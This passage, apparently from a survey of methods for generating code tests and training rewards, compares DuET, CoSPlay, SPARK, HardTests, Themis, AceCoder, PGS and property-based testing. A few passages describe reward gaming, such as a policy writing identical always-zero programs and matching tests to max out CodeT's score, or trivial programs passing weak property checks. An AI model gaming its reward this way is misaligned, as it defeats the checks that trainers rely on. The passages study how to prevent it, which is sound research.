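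### Voting on the expected output

*DUET* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the expected output. An earlier method, TestChain, has the model write a program, runs it on the test's input and records the answer as the expected output. A small coding error then makes the expected output wrong, even if the model understood the problem.

DuET adds a second method for predicting a program's output. The model writes pseudocode, an informal description of the program's steps, and works through those steps itself. It makes several attempts with each method, and DuET chooses the most common answer. If all the answers from one method are the same, they count for more.

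The two routes have different weaknesses. On 76 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition-style tasks, GPT-4 Turbo's results depended on whether the code it had written was correct:

| Source of the expected output | Accuracy when the code is correct | Accuracy when the code is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Running the code | 100 | 39.4 |
| Working through pseudocode | 86.7 | 53.9 |
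| DuET's combined vote | 97.3 | 51.1 |

Working through pseudocode avoids coding errors but becomes unreliable for long calculations, especially those beyond about 100 steps. On a larger set of 442 problems, the combined vote was right 81.1% of the time, compared with 75.5% for a vote among executed programs.

Han and colleagues then used the predicted outputs to choose among 20 programs that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had written for each of 554 easy LiveCodeBench problems. Choosing at random solved 33.9% of the problems, CodeT solved 54.2%, and DuET solved 57.4%. Using only expected outputs from executed code solved 48.6%, fewer than CodeT, even though executing code had predicted outputs more accurately than asking the model directly.

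Han and colleagues suggest that this happened because the code that supplied the answers came from the same source as the candidates. Tests based on the candidates' outputs add little when most candidates are correct. They are least reliable when most candidates are wrong, which is when selection matters most, because they are likely to repeat the candidates' mistakes.

Pseudocode gives the vote some independence from errors made while turning an idea into code, but it doesn't help much when the idea itself is wrong. A model that takes "at most n" to mean "below n" would probably write pseudocode that counts the values below n, and both routes would return 1 instead of 3 for the list [3, 5, 5, 8] with n = 5.

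The gains also shrink on harder problems. On BigCodeBench-Hard with the reasoning model QwQ-32B, choosing without tests solved 24.0% of problems, CodeT solved 22.6%, and DuET solved 25.3%.

### Revising programs and tests together

Unlike the methods above, which choose from a fixed pool, CoSPlay lets the model revise 16 programs and 16 tests for up to five rounds. The model first proposes several ways to solve the problem and lists how each might fail. Half of the test inputs target those possible failures, and the other half are random valid inputs. The model predicts each expected output four times, and CoSPlay keeps the test only if at least three predictions agree.

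Each round then has four steps:

1. Replace programs that fail every test.
2. Among the tests that some but not all programs pass, rewrite the one that the fewest pass.
3. Find the test that the most programs pass without all of them passing, and ask the model to repair the programs that fail it.
4. Replace tests that every program passes or that none pass.

At the end, CoSPlay chooses the program that passes the most tests. If several tie, it runs them on new inputs and takes one from the group that agrees most.

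CoSPlay improved results considerably for small models. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, choosing programs by the model's own tests solved an average of 22.1% of problems across four benchmarks. CodeT raised this to 22.9%, and CoSPlay to 33.2%, about the same as the 32.9% of CURE-7B, which Wang and colleagues had trained with ground-truth tests. The gain was smaller for DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, which improved from 65.7% to 68.2% on a smaller set of problems.

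CoSPlay also raised the average accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model's tests from 14.6% to 78.3%. But accurate tests don't necessarily distinguish good programs from bad ones. On Codeforces, the hardest of the four benchmarks, test accuracy rose from 12.9% to 85.0%, but using the improved tests to choose among the original model's programs raised the success rate only from 7.1% to 13.3%. Many of the tests may have been easy, and there were few correct programs to find.

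CoSPlay tries to counter shared mistakes in its second step, where the model sees the rarely passed test and the programs that pass it, then writes a new test meant to avoid the same faulty agreement. This works if mistakes are rarer than correct answers. In the counting task, mistakes are more common. Four of the ten programs pass the correct tests that contain n, and six pass the misread ones. The second step would therefore rewrite a correct test. The third step would pick a misread test and ask the model to repair the four correct programs so that they pass it, which would make every program in the pool wrong if the model complied.

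The fourth step has a related problem. CoSPlay acknowledges that a test no program passes may have found a mistake that all the programs share. It keeps such tests at the start of a round but replaces them at the end, because they don't help choose or repair programs. It also notes that the whole process can fail when a model is too weak for the benchmark, since passing more tests then no longer indicates a better program.

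### Rewording the problem

A model may misread one wording of a problem and understand another. Taherkhani, Hemmati and colleagues (2026) use this in *SPARK* to get more varied programs and tests. GPT-4o rewords the description in up to 14 ways, for example by changing active verbs to passive, renaming the function or turning an instruction into a question. Another model writes programs and tests for each version, and SPARK scores them all together using CodeT's rule. In one example, the original description repeatedly led to a file with the column heading "field" when the benchmark expected "key". Phrasing the request as a question produced the right heading.

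Rewording a description can also change its meaning. Three of the researchers checked 500 reworded descriptions and judged that 96.4% kept the original meaning, but the share was only 79.6% among descriptions that had been turned into questions.

SPARK was tested with o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on three benchmarks. When it used every kind of rewording, it did worse than CodeT in four of the nine model-benchmark combinations. Another version selected the most useful kinds on one benchmark and applied them to the others. It matched or beat CodeT in all nine, with an average gain of about 1.1 percentage points.

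The paper's largest reported gain, 4.1 points, comes from Gemini on BigCodeBench, where SPARK scored 29.7 and CodeT scored 25.6. Gemini scored 29.1 with the plain prompt, so SPARK improved on that by only 0.6 points. The other 3.5 points of the reported gain come from CodeT scoring below the plain prompt.

Rewording can help when a mistake depends on a particular phrase. In a manual review of 100 cases, the most common explanation for an improvement was a wider range of programs, followed by a wider range of tests and, much less often, a clearer description. None of the 14 kinds of rewording deliberately restates the conditions in a problem, so a phrase such as "at most n" could appear unchanged in every version, and the additional samples could then add votes for the same misreading.

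### Agreement when nothing depends on it

The model in these experiments is not rewarded when its programs agree, so their agreement reflects how it interprets the problem and which mistakes it tends to make. In this setting, agreement often indicates correctness. CoSPlay grouped programs by their outputs and found that wrong programs were mostly alone or in pairs, while correct programs formed larger groups.

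That pattern may not hold if a model is rewarded for agreement. A model trained with CodeT's score as its reward could write the same function ten times, returning 0 for every input, along with ten tests that all expect 0. The score would be 10 × 10 = 100, the highest possible for ten programs and ten tests. A fixed model might occasionally produce something similar by accident, but selecting among its outputs doesn't make it do so more often.

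CoSPlay comes closest to creating that pressure, because it changes programs in response to tests. Its loop stops early when every program passes every test, which can happen because of a shared mistake as well as a correct solution. But the revisions affect only the current problem, and the model starts the next one unchanged, whereas training with the majority answer as the reward would change the model.

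## Dataset studies: expected outputs computed by reference solutions

When a dataset includes reference solutions, the language model only has to choose the inputs, and a reference solution computes the expected outputs. In the counting task, the model's misreading of "at most n" therefore can't make the expected outputs wrong.

Computing expected outputs with a reference solution is a form of differential testing, which runs two implementations on the same inputs and treats any difference in their outputs as a sign of a bug. The name goes back to William McKeeman's 1998 paper *Differential Testing for Software*. Knight and Leveson had already compared programs this way in 1986, when they checked 27 student programs against their gold program. A difference doesn't show which program is wrong, so the method depends on how far the reference can be trusted.

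### From a problem statement to a test suite

For most datasets of this kind, the model first writes a generator, a short program that produces inputs. Models make mistakes when they write out a large input, such as a tree with 100,000 nodes, but they can write a program that builds one. In *CodeContests+* (2025), the generator takes settings such as the size of the input, so one program can produce many tests.

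A second program, the validator, checks each input against the constraints in the problem statement. If the statement guarantees that a list contains at least one number, correct programs may crash on an empty list, so a test with an empty list would penalise them unfairly. The model usually writes the validator too. In *VeriContest* (2026), the model writes each generator along with a proof that every input the generator produces is valid, and a verification tool checks the proof.

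The reference solutions then run on the remaining inputs. If two of them disagree, either the input is invalid or one of the references is wrong. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) runs several human-written programs that have passed a contest's official tests, and keeps an input only if their outputs agree.

Comparing outputs directly doesn't work when a problem has several right answers. One contest problem asks for two different numbers between l and r, the second divisible by the first. With l = 1 and r = 10, both (1, 7) and (2, 8) are right, so a program that prints one pair shouldn't fail because the reference solution printed the other. For such problems the model writes a custom checker, which tests whether an answer meets the stated conditions. *Solvita* (2026) has separate checker templates for problems with one valid answer and problems with several.

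### EvalPlus: more inputs, lower scores

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, used this approach to add tests to HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 problems. They raised the average from 9.6 tests per problem to 764.1 with a tool called EvalPlus. They showed ChatGPT each problem's reference solution and asked for difficult inputs, which gave them about 30 per problem. EvalPlus then made many small changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. For 83 problems, the researchers also wrote input conditions by hand to filter out invalid inputs.

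Scores fell for nearly all of the 26 models tested. The table gives pass@1 for four of them on the original benchmark and the extended version, HumanEval+.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2 | 64.6 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3 | 67.1 |

The additional tests also changed the ranking, moving both CodeLlama models ahead of ChatGPT. The original tests had missed a bug in one ChatGPT program, which was supposed to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. The program sorted the elements and then converted the result to a set, which doesn't preserve order.

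Most of the extra tests were redundant. A subset of about 16 tests per problem gave GPT-4 a score of 78.0, close to the 76.2 from the full suite. Tests chosen only for code coverage gave 86.0, so many wrong programs still passed. Tests chosen because they had caught other models' wrong programs gave 78.7.

Liu and colleagues also wrote new solutions, compared them with HumanEval's reference solutions, and found 18 defects in the references, ten of them logic errors. A missing pair of brackets made one date checker reject 31 December 1999. A faulty reference solution can do more harm than a single faulty test, because it gives a wrong expected output for every input that triggers the fault.

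HumanEval+ is still in use, for example in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026). MBPP has a similar extension, and the section on audits covers training against both versions.

### HardTests: reference solutions at the scale of training

He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, applied the procedure to tens of thousands of contest problems and called the resulting dataset HardTests. Their pipeline gives GPT-4o a problem and a correct program, and asks for inputs in several ways:

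1. GPT-4o writes ten small inputs directly.
2. It writes a generator for random inputs within the permitted ranges.
3. If the answers fall into categories such as "yes" and "no", it instead writes one generator per category. Otherwise nearly every random input might have the answer "no", and a program that always printed "no" would pass.
4. It describes flawed programs that someone might write, works out when they would fail, and writes generators for those cases.

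A problem from AtCoder, a programming-contest website, shows why the last kind matters. The input is a row of up to 100,000 squares with different heights, and the task is to find the longest walk to the right that never goes uphill. A program from a Qwen model tried every starting square in turn. On random heights, each walk ends almost at once, so the program finished in time and passed. GPT-4o also wrote a generator for a steadily descending row, where every walk continues to the end, and on that input the program ran out of time.

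The pipeline gets expected outputs by running up to eight human-written programs per problem. If two of them give equivalent outputs on more than 90% of the inputs, it accepts the outputs they share. Custom checkers handle the 25.4% of problems where a plain comparison wouldn't work.

Allowing up to 10% disagreement could remove useful tests. Suppose one of two references for the counting task contained the misreading, and n appeared in 5% of the lists. The two programs would agree on at least 95% of inputs, so the pipeline would accept them. If it then kept only the tests on which they agreed, it would lose every test that could expose the misreading. This error is unlikely in a program that has passed a contest's official tests, but a rarer boundary error could go undetected in the same way.

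He et al. collected 47,136 problems from 13 contest platforms. About 32,500 of these had at least one human solution and used standard input and output. The pipeline produced valid tests for 26,600 of those (81.9%). In 6.62% of cases all the supposedly correct programs were wrong, in 5.85% no outputs passed the agreement step, and in 3.72% GPT-4o produced no valid inputs.

The researchers then compared HardTests with the tests in CodeContests and TACO, another large collection of contest problems. They measured precision (the share of passing programs that are correct) and recall (the share of correct programs that pass). They used AtCoder's official tests and the verdicts of Codeforces, another contest website, as the ground truth. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

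| Programs written by | TACO | CodeContests | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.0 / 79.0 | 51.6 / 86.0 | 79.2 / 91.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 70.2 / 78.9 | 61.8 / 89.6 | 81.5 / 95.4 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 / 75.4 | 84.7 / 89.0 | 93.2 / 96.5 |
| People | 81.5 / 80.8 | 77.9 / 86.3 | 79.1 / 93.0 |

HardTests did best on both measures for all three models. For programs written by people, TACO had slightly higher precision but rejected about a fifth of the correct programs. He et al. explain that weaker programmers more often write programs that are correct but too slow, and that large tests catch these programs. Of the models' failed programs, 30.0% exceeded the time limit, compared with 14.9% of people's.

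TACO's lower recall comes partly from its lack of custom checkers. For example, one problem asks for the result of a division and allows a small error. TACO's tests failed a correct program because it printed the answer with a different number of decimal places.

HardTests still lets many wrong programs through on hard problems. At the highest difficulty level, only 55.9% of the 7-billion-parameter model's programs that passed HardTests were correct, compared with 17.8% of those that passed TACO's tests. The model probably solves so few of these problems that even if the tests miss only a small share of its wrong programs, those make up much of what passes. These figures may not match the rates in training. For model-written programs on Codeforces, the researchers checked half of the cases where the test suites disagreed but only 5% of those where they agreed, which may give disputed programs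 too much weight.

### Effect on training

To see whether better tests improve training, He and colleagues used GRPO to train two copies of Qwen3-4B on the same 5,000 or so problems, one with TACO's tests and the other with HardTests. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. They evaluated both models on 105 LiveCodeBench problems using pass@10, the share of problems solved by at least one of ten attempts.

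| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5 | 56.2 |
| Trained with TACO's tests | 37.0 | 57.1 |
| Trained with HardTests | 39.4 | 64.8 |

The gain in pass@1 over the untrained model is about one problem out of 105, too small to mean much. The gain in pass@10 is about nine problems, which is more convincing, but it comes from a single training run with each set of tests. The experiment supports the claim that better tests help but gives only a rough idea of how much.

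### Themis: wrong programs and slow ones

*Themis* (Ye, Liu and colleagues) studied two kinds of programs that pass tests when they shouldn't: wrong programs and slow ones, which it calls slow positives. A slow program may give the right answer on every input but be too slow to be useful at the input sizes the problem allows. If the tests are all small, it earns the same reward as a fast program, so the reward does not push the policy toward the better algorithm.

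Themis has a model write a validator and a generator for ordinary, boundary and complex inputs, then runs a reference solution to get the expected outputs. To reduce training compute, it has models of different sizes write faulty programs and keeps only the tests that expose them and those with the longest and shortest inputs. This leaves about 20 tests per problem, roughly a fifth of the original number.

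Themis produced tests for 92.1% of TACO's problems when DeepSeek-R1 wrote the generators, according to the paper's results table. The full suites caught 95.6% of wrong programs and the reduced ones 94.7%, compared with 89.3% for TACO's own tests. These wrong programs came from the same method that Themis uses to choose which tests to keep, so the result for the reduced suites may be too favourable. Ye and colleagues don't report how many correct programs the tests reject.

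They trained four Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters and averaged the scores on LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct rose from 57.2 to 57.9 with TACO's tests and to 59.4 with tests from Themis. Across the four models, average scores were 0.8 to 1.8 points higher with Themis's tests than with TACO's. (For one model, the paper prints an average of 56.7, but the individual scores average 53.9, which is the figure used here.) The results don't separate the benefit of rejecting slow programs from that of rejecting wrong ones.

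### When no human solution exists

Contest websites have plenty of accepted solutions, but a new problem written by a model has none, so another model has to supply the reference solution. Its answers can stay fixed during training, but it may share the policy's mistakes, especially if the two models come from the same family.

*ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) filters model-written tests using a stronger model's solutions. GPT-4o-mini rewrote 124,000 coding questions and wrote about 20 tests for each, including the expected outputs. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct then wrote a program for each question, and the researchers discarded every test that this program failed. They also dropped questions with fewer than five tests left, leaving 87,000 questions and 1.38 million tests.

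Two models from different developers therefore agree on each surviving test. In the counting task, if GPT-4o-mini read "at most n" correctly and the Qwen model misread it, the filter would discard the tests with n in the list. The remaining tests would be correct but would not expose the mistake. If both models misread the phrase, the wrong tests would survive. Zeng and colleagues trained smaller Qwen2.5 models as policies, so these probably share some of the filtering model's misreadings.

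Training against these tests raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base from 53.0 to 78.0 on HumanEval+ in 80 steps. The instruction-tuned version's average over all benchmarks rose only from 55.2 to 55.9, and its HumanEval+ score fell from 86.0 to 84.8. The tests contain a useful signal, but the base model's large gain may mostly reflect how much it had left to learn.

KodCode, also from 2025, relies even more on language models, which generate the questions, the reference solutions and the tests, according to He and colleagues. The same misreading of a question could therefore affect both the reference solution and the tests. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, though, the main problem was weak tests. When they trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 10,000 random KodCode problems, its average fell from 57.2 to 56.7. Rewards quickly approached 1, so most advantages were near zero and the policy learned little,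 as in the counting example with n = 6. Removing easy problems and those with few tests raised the average to 57.7, and adding tests from Themis raised it to 58.8.

rStar-Coder, another 2025 dataset, uses agreement among several model-written solutions to establish the expected outputs. This protects against one solution's accidental error, but not against a misreading that most of the solutions share. The vote stays fixed during training, but a policy from the same family as the voters may start with the same misreading.

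He and colleagues tested another substitute, which builds on an earlier method called ALGO. A model writes a brute-force solution, a simple program that tries every possibility and is too slow for large inputs. This program supplies the expected outputs for ten small but tricky inputs. An eleventh input has the maximum size, and a program passes it by finishing in time. On 165 AtCoder problems, 17.7% of wrong programs passed these tests, compared with 32.5% for tests made by AceCoder's method. Both methods rejected less than 3% of correct programs.

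The difference seems to come mostly from the inputs. AceCoder's test writer has to state each output itself, which favours small cases. The filter also tends to remove longer tests because they are more likely to contain errors. On one problem that allows 100,000 main dishes and 100,000 side dishes, AceCoder's tests never had more than five of either. A brute-force program makes it easier to get the algorithm right but doesn't correct a misreading of the problem.

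### The model still chooses the inputs

Even a perfect reference solution can't expose a mistake on inputs that no test covers. Code-A1, discussed in a later section, uses a reference solution to correct expected outputs during training and has the same limit.

In the counting task, suppose the reference is perfect and the generator draws five values and a limit n at random from 1 to 1,000,000. The list contains n about 5 times in a million, so even 1,000 tests have only about a 0.5% chance of including such a list. If the generator instead draws from 1 to 10, the list contains n 41% of the time, and ten tests have a 99.5% chance of including such a list.

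If n is never in the list, correct programs and programs based on a misreading all pass, so the reward does not train the policy to favor the correct reading.

HardTests provides direct evidence that inputs matter, because it varied them while keeping the source of the expected outputs the same. For programs from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, tests with directly written inputs had a precision of 42.4%. Adding the random and category-based generators raised it to 64.7%, and adding the generators aimed at flawed programs raised it to 79.2%.

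Test quality also depends on which model writes the tests. On the hardest of 500 AtCoder problems, precision was 76.8% with Qwen3-Coder, 84.2% with GPT-4o and 93.2% with Claude 4 Sonnet. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) found that all the models it evaluated struggled to expose harder faults, and even the best were well behind human experts. Newer models may have narrowed that gap.

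The model can influence more than the inputs. If it writes a validator that wrongly forbids n from appearing in the list, the pipeline will discard the most important tests. Writing a custom checker gives the model even more influence, because the checker decides whether an answer passes. A quarter of the problems in HardTests depend on a custom checker.

Asking the model to target flawed programs helps only if it can identify the flaw. A model that misreads "at most n" as "below n" is unlikely to list that misreading among the possible mistakes. HardTests reduces this risk by showing the model a correct program, whose code contains the comparison "less than or equal to n". Without the correct program, a generator may never write the input needed to expose the flaw. The section on planted-error experiments discusses this problem.

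## Testing experiments: properties and metamorphic relations

A program can fail a test even when nobody knows the right answer. For example, a sorting function must return the same values it received, and they must be in order. A test can check both conditions without a sorted copy to compare against. Properties like these are therefore attractive for problems that have no reference solution, including those that models invent.

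In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) define a property P of a program f formally:

for every input x: if x is valid, then P(x, f(x)) is true

There are usually too many inputs to try them all, so a property-based test samples them.

### The testing loop

Claessen and Hughes introduced property-based testing in 2000 with QuickCheck, a library for the programming language Haskell. Hypothesis is a similar library for Python. The programmer supplies a property and a generator that produces valid inputs, and the library does the rest:

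1. Draw a random input from the generator.
2. Run the program on it and check the property.
3. Repeat until a check fails or the budget runs out (100 inputs by default in Hypothesis).
4. Shrink the failing input by trying smaller versions and keeping the smallest that still fails.

*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program that splits a list around its first value, sorts the smaller and larger values separately, and drops any other copies of the first value. Given [0, 0], it returns [0]. That output passes a test that checks only the order, but fails one that also checks that each value appears as many times as it does in the input. When a long list fails the second test, shrinking can reduce it to one as short as [0, 0].

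A metamorphic relation involves at least two runs of the program. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, credits T. Y. Chen with first proposing the idea. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) uses a definition from Chen's work, in which a relation between the inputs implies a relation between the outputs. Wang and Zhu (2024), in *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing*, give the example of the sine function, where sin(x) = sin(π − x). If a program's answers for x and π − x differ by more than rounding error, it has a bug, whatever the true value of sin(x).

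### The counting task without an answer key

The table shows how four programs for the counting task do on four checks that need no expected output.

| Check | Correct program | Misread program (counts values below n) | Always returns 0 | Returns the list's length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The count is between 0 and the list's length | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Shuffling the list doesn't change the count | pass | pass | pass | pass |
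| Adding a copy of n raises the count by one | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Adding the value n + 1 doesn't change the count | pass | pass | pass | fail |

The shuffling check catches programs whose output depends on the order of the list. The misreading has nothing to do with order, so programs based on either reading pass. A program that ignores its input and always returns 0 also passes, because its answer never changes.

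Adding a copy of n does separate the two readings. With the list [3, 5, 5, 8] and n = 5, the correct count rises from 3 to 4, while the misread count stays at 1. This relation also solves a problem from the previous section, where random lists of numbers up to a million almost never contained n. Because the check adds n to the list, any starting list, even an empty one, exposes the misreading.

A few more relations would specify the function completely. An empty list has a count of 0, adding a value of at most n raises the count by one, and adding a larger value leaves it unchanged. Any list can be built one value at a time, so only the correct function satisfies all of these. But whoever writes the check now has to interpret the phrase "at most n". If a model writes its misreading into these relations, every correct program will fail and every program based on the same misreading will pass.

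A check is independent of the policy only if its author is independent of the policy, or if it derives from something the policy didn't write, such as a library's documentation or a human-written example. The shuffling relation doesn't involve the disputed phrase, so any model can easily get it right, but testing it can't catch the mistake.

### Bugs in human-written software

Much of the experience with model-written properties comes from testing human-written software. An early study, *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (Vikram, Lemieux and colleagues, 2023), gave models the documentation of 40 Python functions. With the best model and prompt, about 42% of the tests ran without error and passed on the library. Most of the other tests probably failed because of faults in the tests themselves, since the libraries were established.

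In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that reads a module's code and documentation, writes properties, runs them with Hypothesis, and revises any test whose failure looks like a false alarm. The agent produced 984 bug reports from 933 modules in 100 Python packages, at an average cost of $5.56 per report. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 reports drawn from the 80% that the model had ranked highest. They judged 56% to be real bugs and 32% to be bugs worth reporting. Of the 21 reports with a perfect score on a later ranking, 18 described real bugs.

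One real bug was in NumPy, a widely used numerical library. A function that draws random numbers from a distribution with no negative values sometimes returned negative ones, and the maintainers accepted a fix. The agent also tested an equally plausible property, that Easter falls on a Sunday, which led to a complaint about a date library. The maintainers replied that the non-Sunday dates were intended and came from a difference between calendars, so the agent had tested something the library never promised.

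Naziri and colleagues tried this agent and the earlier documentation-based method on ten larger programs, including databases and compilers, using Claude Opus 5. They sampled 30 distinct test failures from each method. Nine of the 30 from the agent were real bugs, compared with four of the 30 from the documentation-based method. These rates aren't comparable with the 56% above, because Maaz and colleagues sampled finished reports that the agent had already screened. The agent's tests were still useful for finding bugs. Naziri and colleagues filed 180 reports, 44 of which duplicated other people's. Maintainers had confirmed 65 of the remaining 136 and rejected three, and the rest were awaiting a response.

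Some of these tests are close to reference solutions. To test cronie, a program that schedules jobs, the agent wrote a 92-line Python model of the manual page and compared the model's schedule with cronie's. This exposed a job that ran on a Monday when it shouldn't have. But the agent wrote both the model and the test, so any misreading of the manual would make the expected schedule wrong.

In real software, the number of bugs a test missed is unknown, so PBT-Bench measures it by planting 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries. The bugs were chosen so that ordinary random inputs almost never trigger them. When told to use Hypothesis, models found between 42.1% and 83.4% of the bugs. The models missed different bugs, so the eight original models, pooled across two prompts, reliably found 99.5%, 12.7 points more than the best single combination of model and prompt.

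These results are good for finding bugs, because a person can discard the false alarms. When the properties are used to compute a reward, no one discards the false alarms, so a wrong property penalises correct programs.

### Checking model-written programs

In *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, Holloway, Wang and colleagues ran model-written property tests on programs that had already passed the unit tests of two benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 wrote the programs, and between 2.8% and 15.3% of them failed. On one benchmark, MBPP+, 3.6% to 7.4% of programs failed even though they had also passed the held-out tests. They had different models write the properties and concluded that the rates didn't come from a model favouring its own code. A failure can still mean that the property is wrong, so these aren't all confirmed bugs. In a manual audit, 26% of the failures led to real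 bugs in the benchmarks' reference solutions.

Useful metamorphic relations are hard to find for an arbitrary program, so Wang and Zhu use one relation for every problem. If two descriptions mean the same thing, the programs written from them should behave the same way. GPT-4 wrote a program for each HumanEval problem, then reworded the description five times and wrote a program for each new version. The method ran all six programs on up to 20 generated inputs and flagged the original if more than half of the other five ever disagreed with it.

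GPT-4 wrote incorrect programs for 24 of the 164 problems. The method flagged 18 of these and also 12 of the 140 correct programs. Of the 134 programs it accepted, 128 (95.5%) were correct, compared with 85.4% of all programs before the check. Using seven rewordings instead of five caught no additional incorrect programs but raised the false alarms from 8.6% to 11.4% of correct programs.

This is a useful filter, but the relation is about the model that writes the programs, not the counting function or any other task. In effect it measures agreement among the versions, so like SPARK's rewordings, it can't expose a misreading that every version repeats.

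### Repairing programs with properties

*PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025), first titled *Use Property-Based Testing to Bridge LLM Code Generation and Validation*, uses failed properties to help a model fix its code. One model, the Generator, writes a program. Another, the Tester, proposes five properties and 64 inputs. PGS discards any property that contradicts the problem's public examples, inserts the rest into the program as checks, and runs it. If a check fails, the Generator gets the violated property and the shortest input that violates it, then revises the program. This continues for up to five rounds.

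The method is based on the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding one. He and colleagues tested this on 100 LiveCodeBench problems with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They counted a property as a success if it distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones.

| Difficulty | Wrote a correct program | Wrote a successful property | The same, after filtering with public examples |
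|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90.6% | 93.8% | 96.9% |
| Medium | 67.6% | 91.2% | 94.1% |
| Hard | 32.4% | 76.5% | 88.2% |

The large gap on hard problems is probably the best argument for having models write properties instead of expected outputs. But there were only 34 hard problems, and the result doesn't show how often a bad property and a bad program contained the same mistake.

On the full LiveCodeBench set, PGS raised the same model's pass@1 from 64.4 to 76.5. CodeT reached 70.8, and Self-Debug, in which a model explains and corrects its own code, reached 72.5. With PGS, Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 63.1 to 75.5. Every method had access to the same public examples.

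In a breakdown of the DeepSeek gain, giving the model the shortest failing input raised the score by 2.8 points. Adding properties contributed 1.3, filtering them against the public examples another 3.1, and repeating the process 4.9. The filter added more than twice as much as the unfiltered properties, and its evidence, the public examples, came from the problem rather than the model.

In the counting task, a public example with the list [3, 5, 5, 8], n = 5 and the answer 3 would eliminate the false property that the result equals the number of values below n, but an example without n in the list would not. Metamorphic relations are also hard to filter. Checking the false claim that adding a copy of n to the list doesn't change the result would also require the right answer for the longer list.

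The experiment also gives a rough detection rate. Before repair, 25.3% of programs gave a wrong answer without crashing. Adding the checks cut this to 12.6%, because about half of those programs now failed a check. The other half satisfied every property on every input tried. The share of passing programs stayed at 64.4%, so the checks seem to have raised few or no false alarms.

He and colleagues also argue that properties break what they call the cycle of self-deception, in which a model's tests repeat its program's mistakes. Their evidence is that the method still works when a different model acts as the Tester. The DeepSeek model that wrote the programs scored 76.5 when it was also the Tester, 76.1 with Qwen3-30B as the Tester and 74.9 with Qwen2.5. So a weaker Tester can still help, but using a more independent one did not raise the score. The Testers may not have been very independent,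 since DeepSeek built its 32-billion-parameter version of R1 on a Qwen2.5 model.

### Weak properties and wrong ones

*Beyond Superficial Tests* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents PROBE, a system that strengthens weak properties by having an agent try to write a wrong program that satisfies them. Each success reveals a loophole and a way to close it. For the shuffling check, the agent could submit a program that always returns 0. PROBE raised the mutation score, the share of deliberately altered programs that the tests reject, by 9.79% over earlier methods. Developers have confirmed 45 bugs it found in widely used libraries.

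This should work well against trivial programs, which are easy to recognise as wrong. It is less likely to help with a misreading that the agent shares, because the agent won't recognise a program based on that misreading as wrong.

Revising a property can also make it weaker. *PropGen* (2026), which tests mobile apps, found 127 model-written properties that raised false alarms and repaired 118 of them. Most could be fixed by changing when the property applied or what outcome it required. Such changes make sense when the app is right and the property is wrong. But if a training system revised a property whenever the policy's programs failed it, the property could gradually change to allow the policy's mistakes, and it would then no longer be an anchor.

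### Properties as a training reward

*Option-GRPO* (Kadam, 2026) is a rare test of using properties as a reward for code. The policy, Qwen3-32B, learned to use 12 Python libraries that it knew little about. The property tests, which the policy could not change, were generated automatically from assertions in the libraries' source code and from type annotations, which state what kind of value each function accepts and returns. They checked, for example, that an output had the right type and that running the program again gave the same result.

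The main reward was 0.3 for a program that crashed, 0.7 for one that returned a value of the right type, and 1 for one that passed the property tests. Trivial programs can earn a high reward under this scheme. In the counting task, a program that always returns 0 would earn at least 0.7 for returning an integer, and the full 1 if the tests checked only the type and repeatability.

Kadam tested the trained models on the study's own tasks and on 132 tasks from official tutorials and documentation. Property tests scored the first set, and comparison with a reference solution's outputs scored the second. Plain GRPO used only the reward just described. Option-GRPO also taught the policy common sequences of library calls, moved from easy tasks to hard ones, and added small rewards for code quality and for agreement among samples. The scores are pass@1.

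| Model | Study's tasks, property tests | Tutorial tasks, reference outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.5 | 21.4 |
| Plain GRPO | 52.7 | 43.6 |
| Option-GRPO | 61.4 | 51.8 |

The policy learned more than how to satisfy the properties. With plain GRPO, its score on the tutorial tasks doubled, which couldn't have happened if it had been writing mostly trivial programs.

Many programs passed the property tests but gave wrong outputs. Kadam pooled the passing programs from both trained models and compared their outputs with reference outputs. They matched in 95.4% of cases for tasks with a single library call, but in only 76.6% for complete programs, the hardest tasks. To check for reward gaming, Kadam looked at all programs that returned the right type of value. The output was wrong in 18.2% of cases after plain GRPO and 8.1% after Option-GRPO. Because both models had been trained,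 this comparison can't show whether training made such programs more common.

Type annotations are also an unusually safe source of properties, because they don't depend on a model's reading of the problem. Where a model writes the properties from a problem description, as in PGS, the experiments here cover only testing and repair. They don't show how a policy would behave after thousands of updates against the same checks, which in PGS let through half of the wrong programs.

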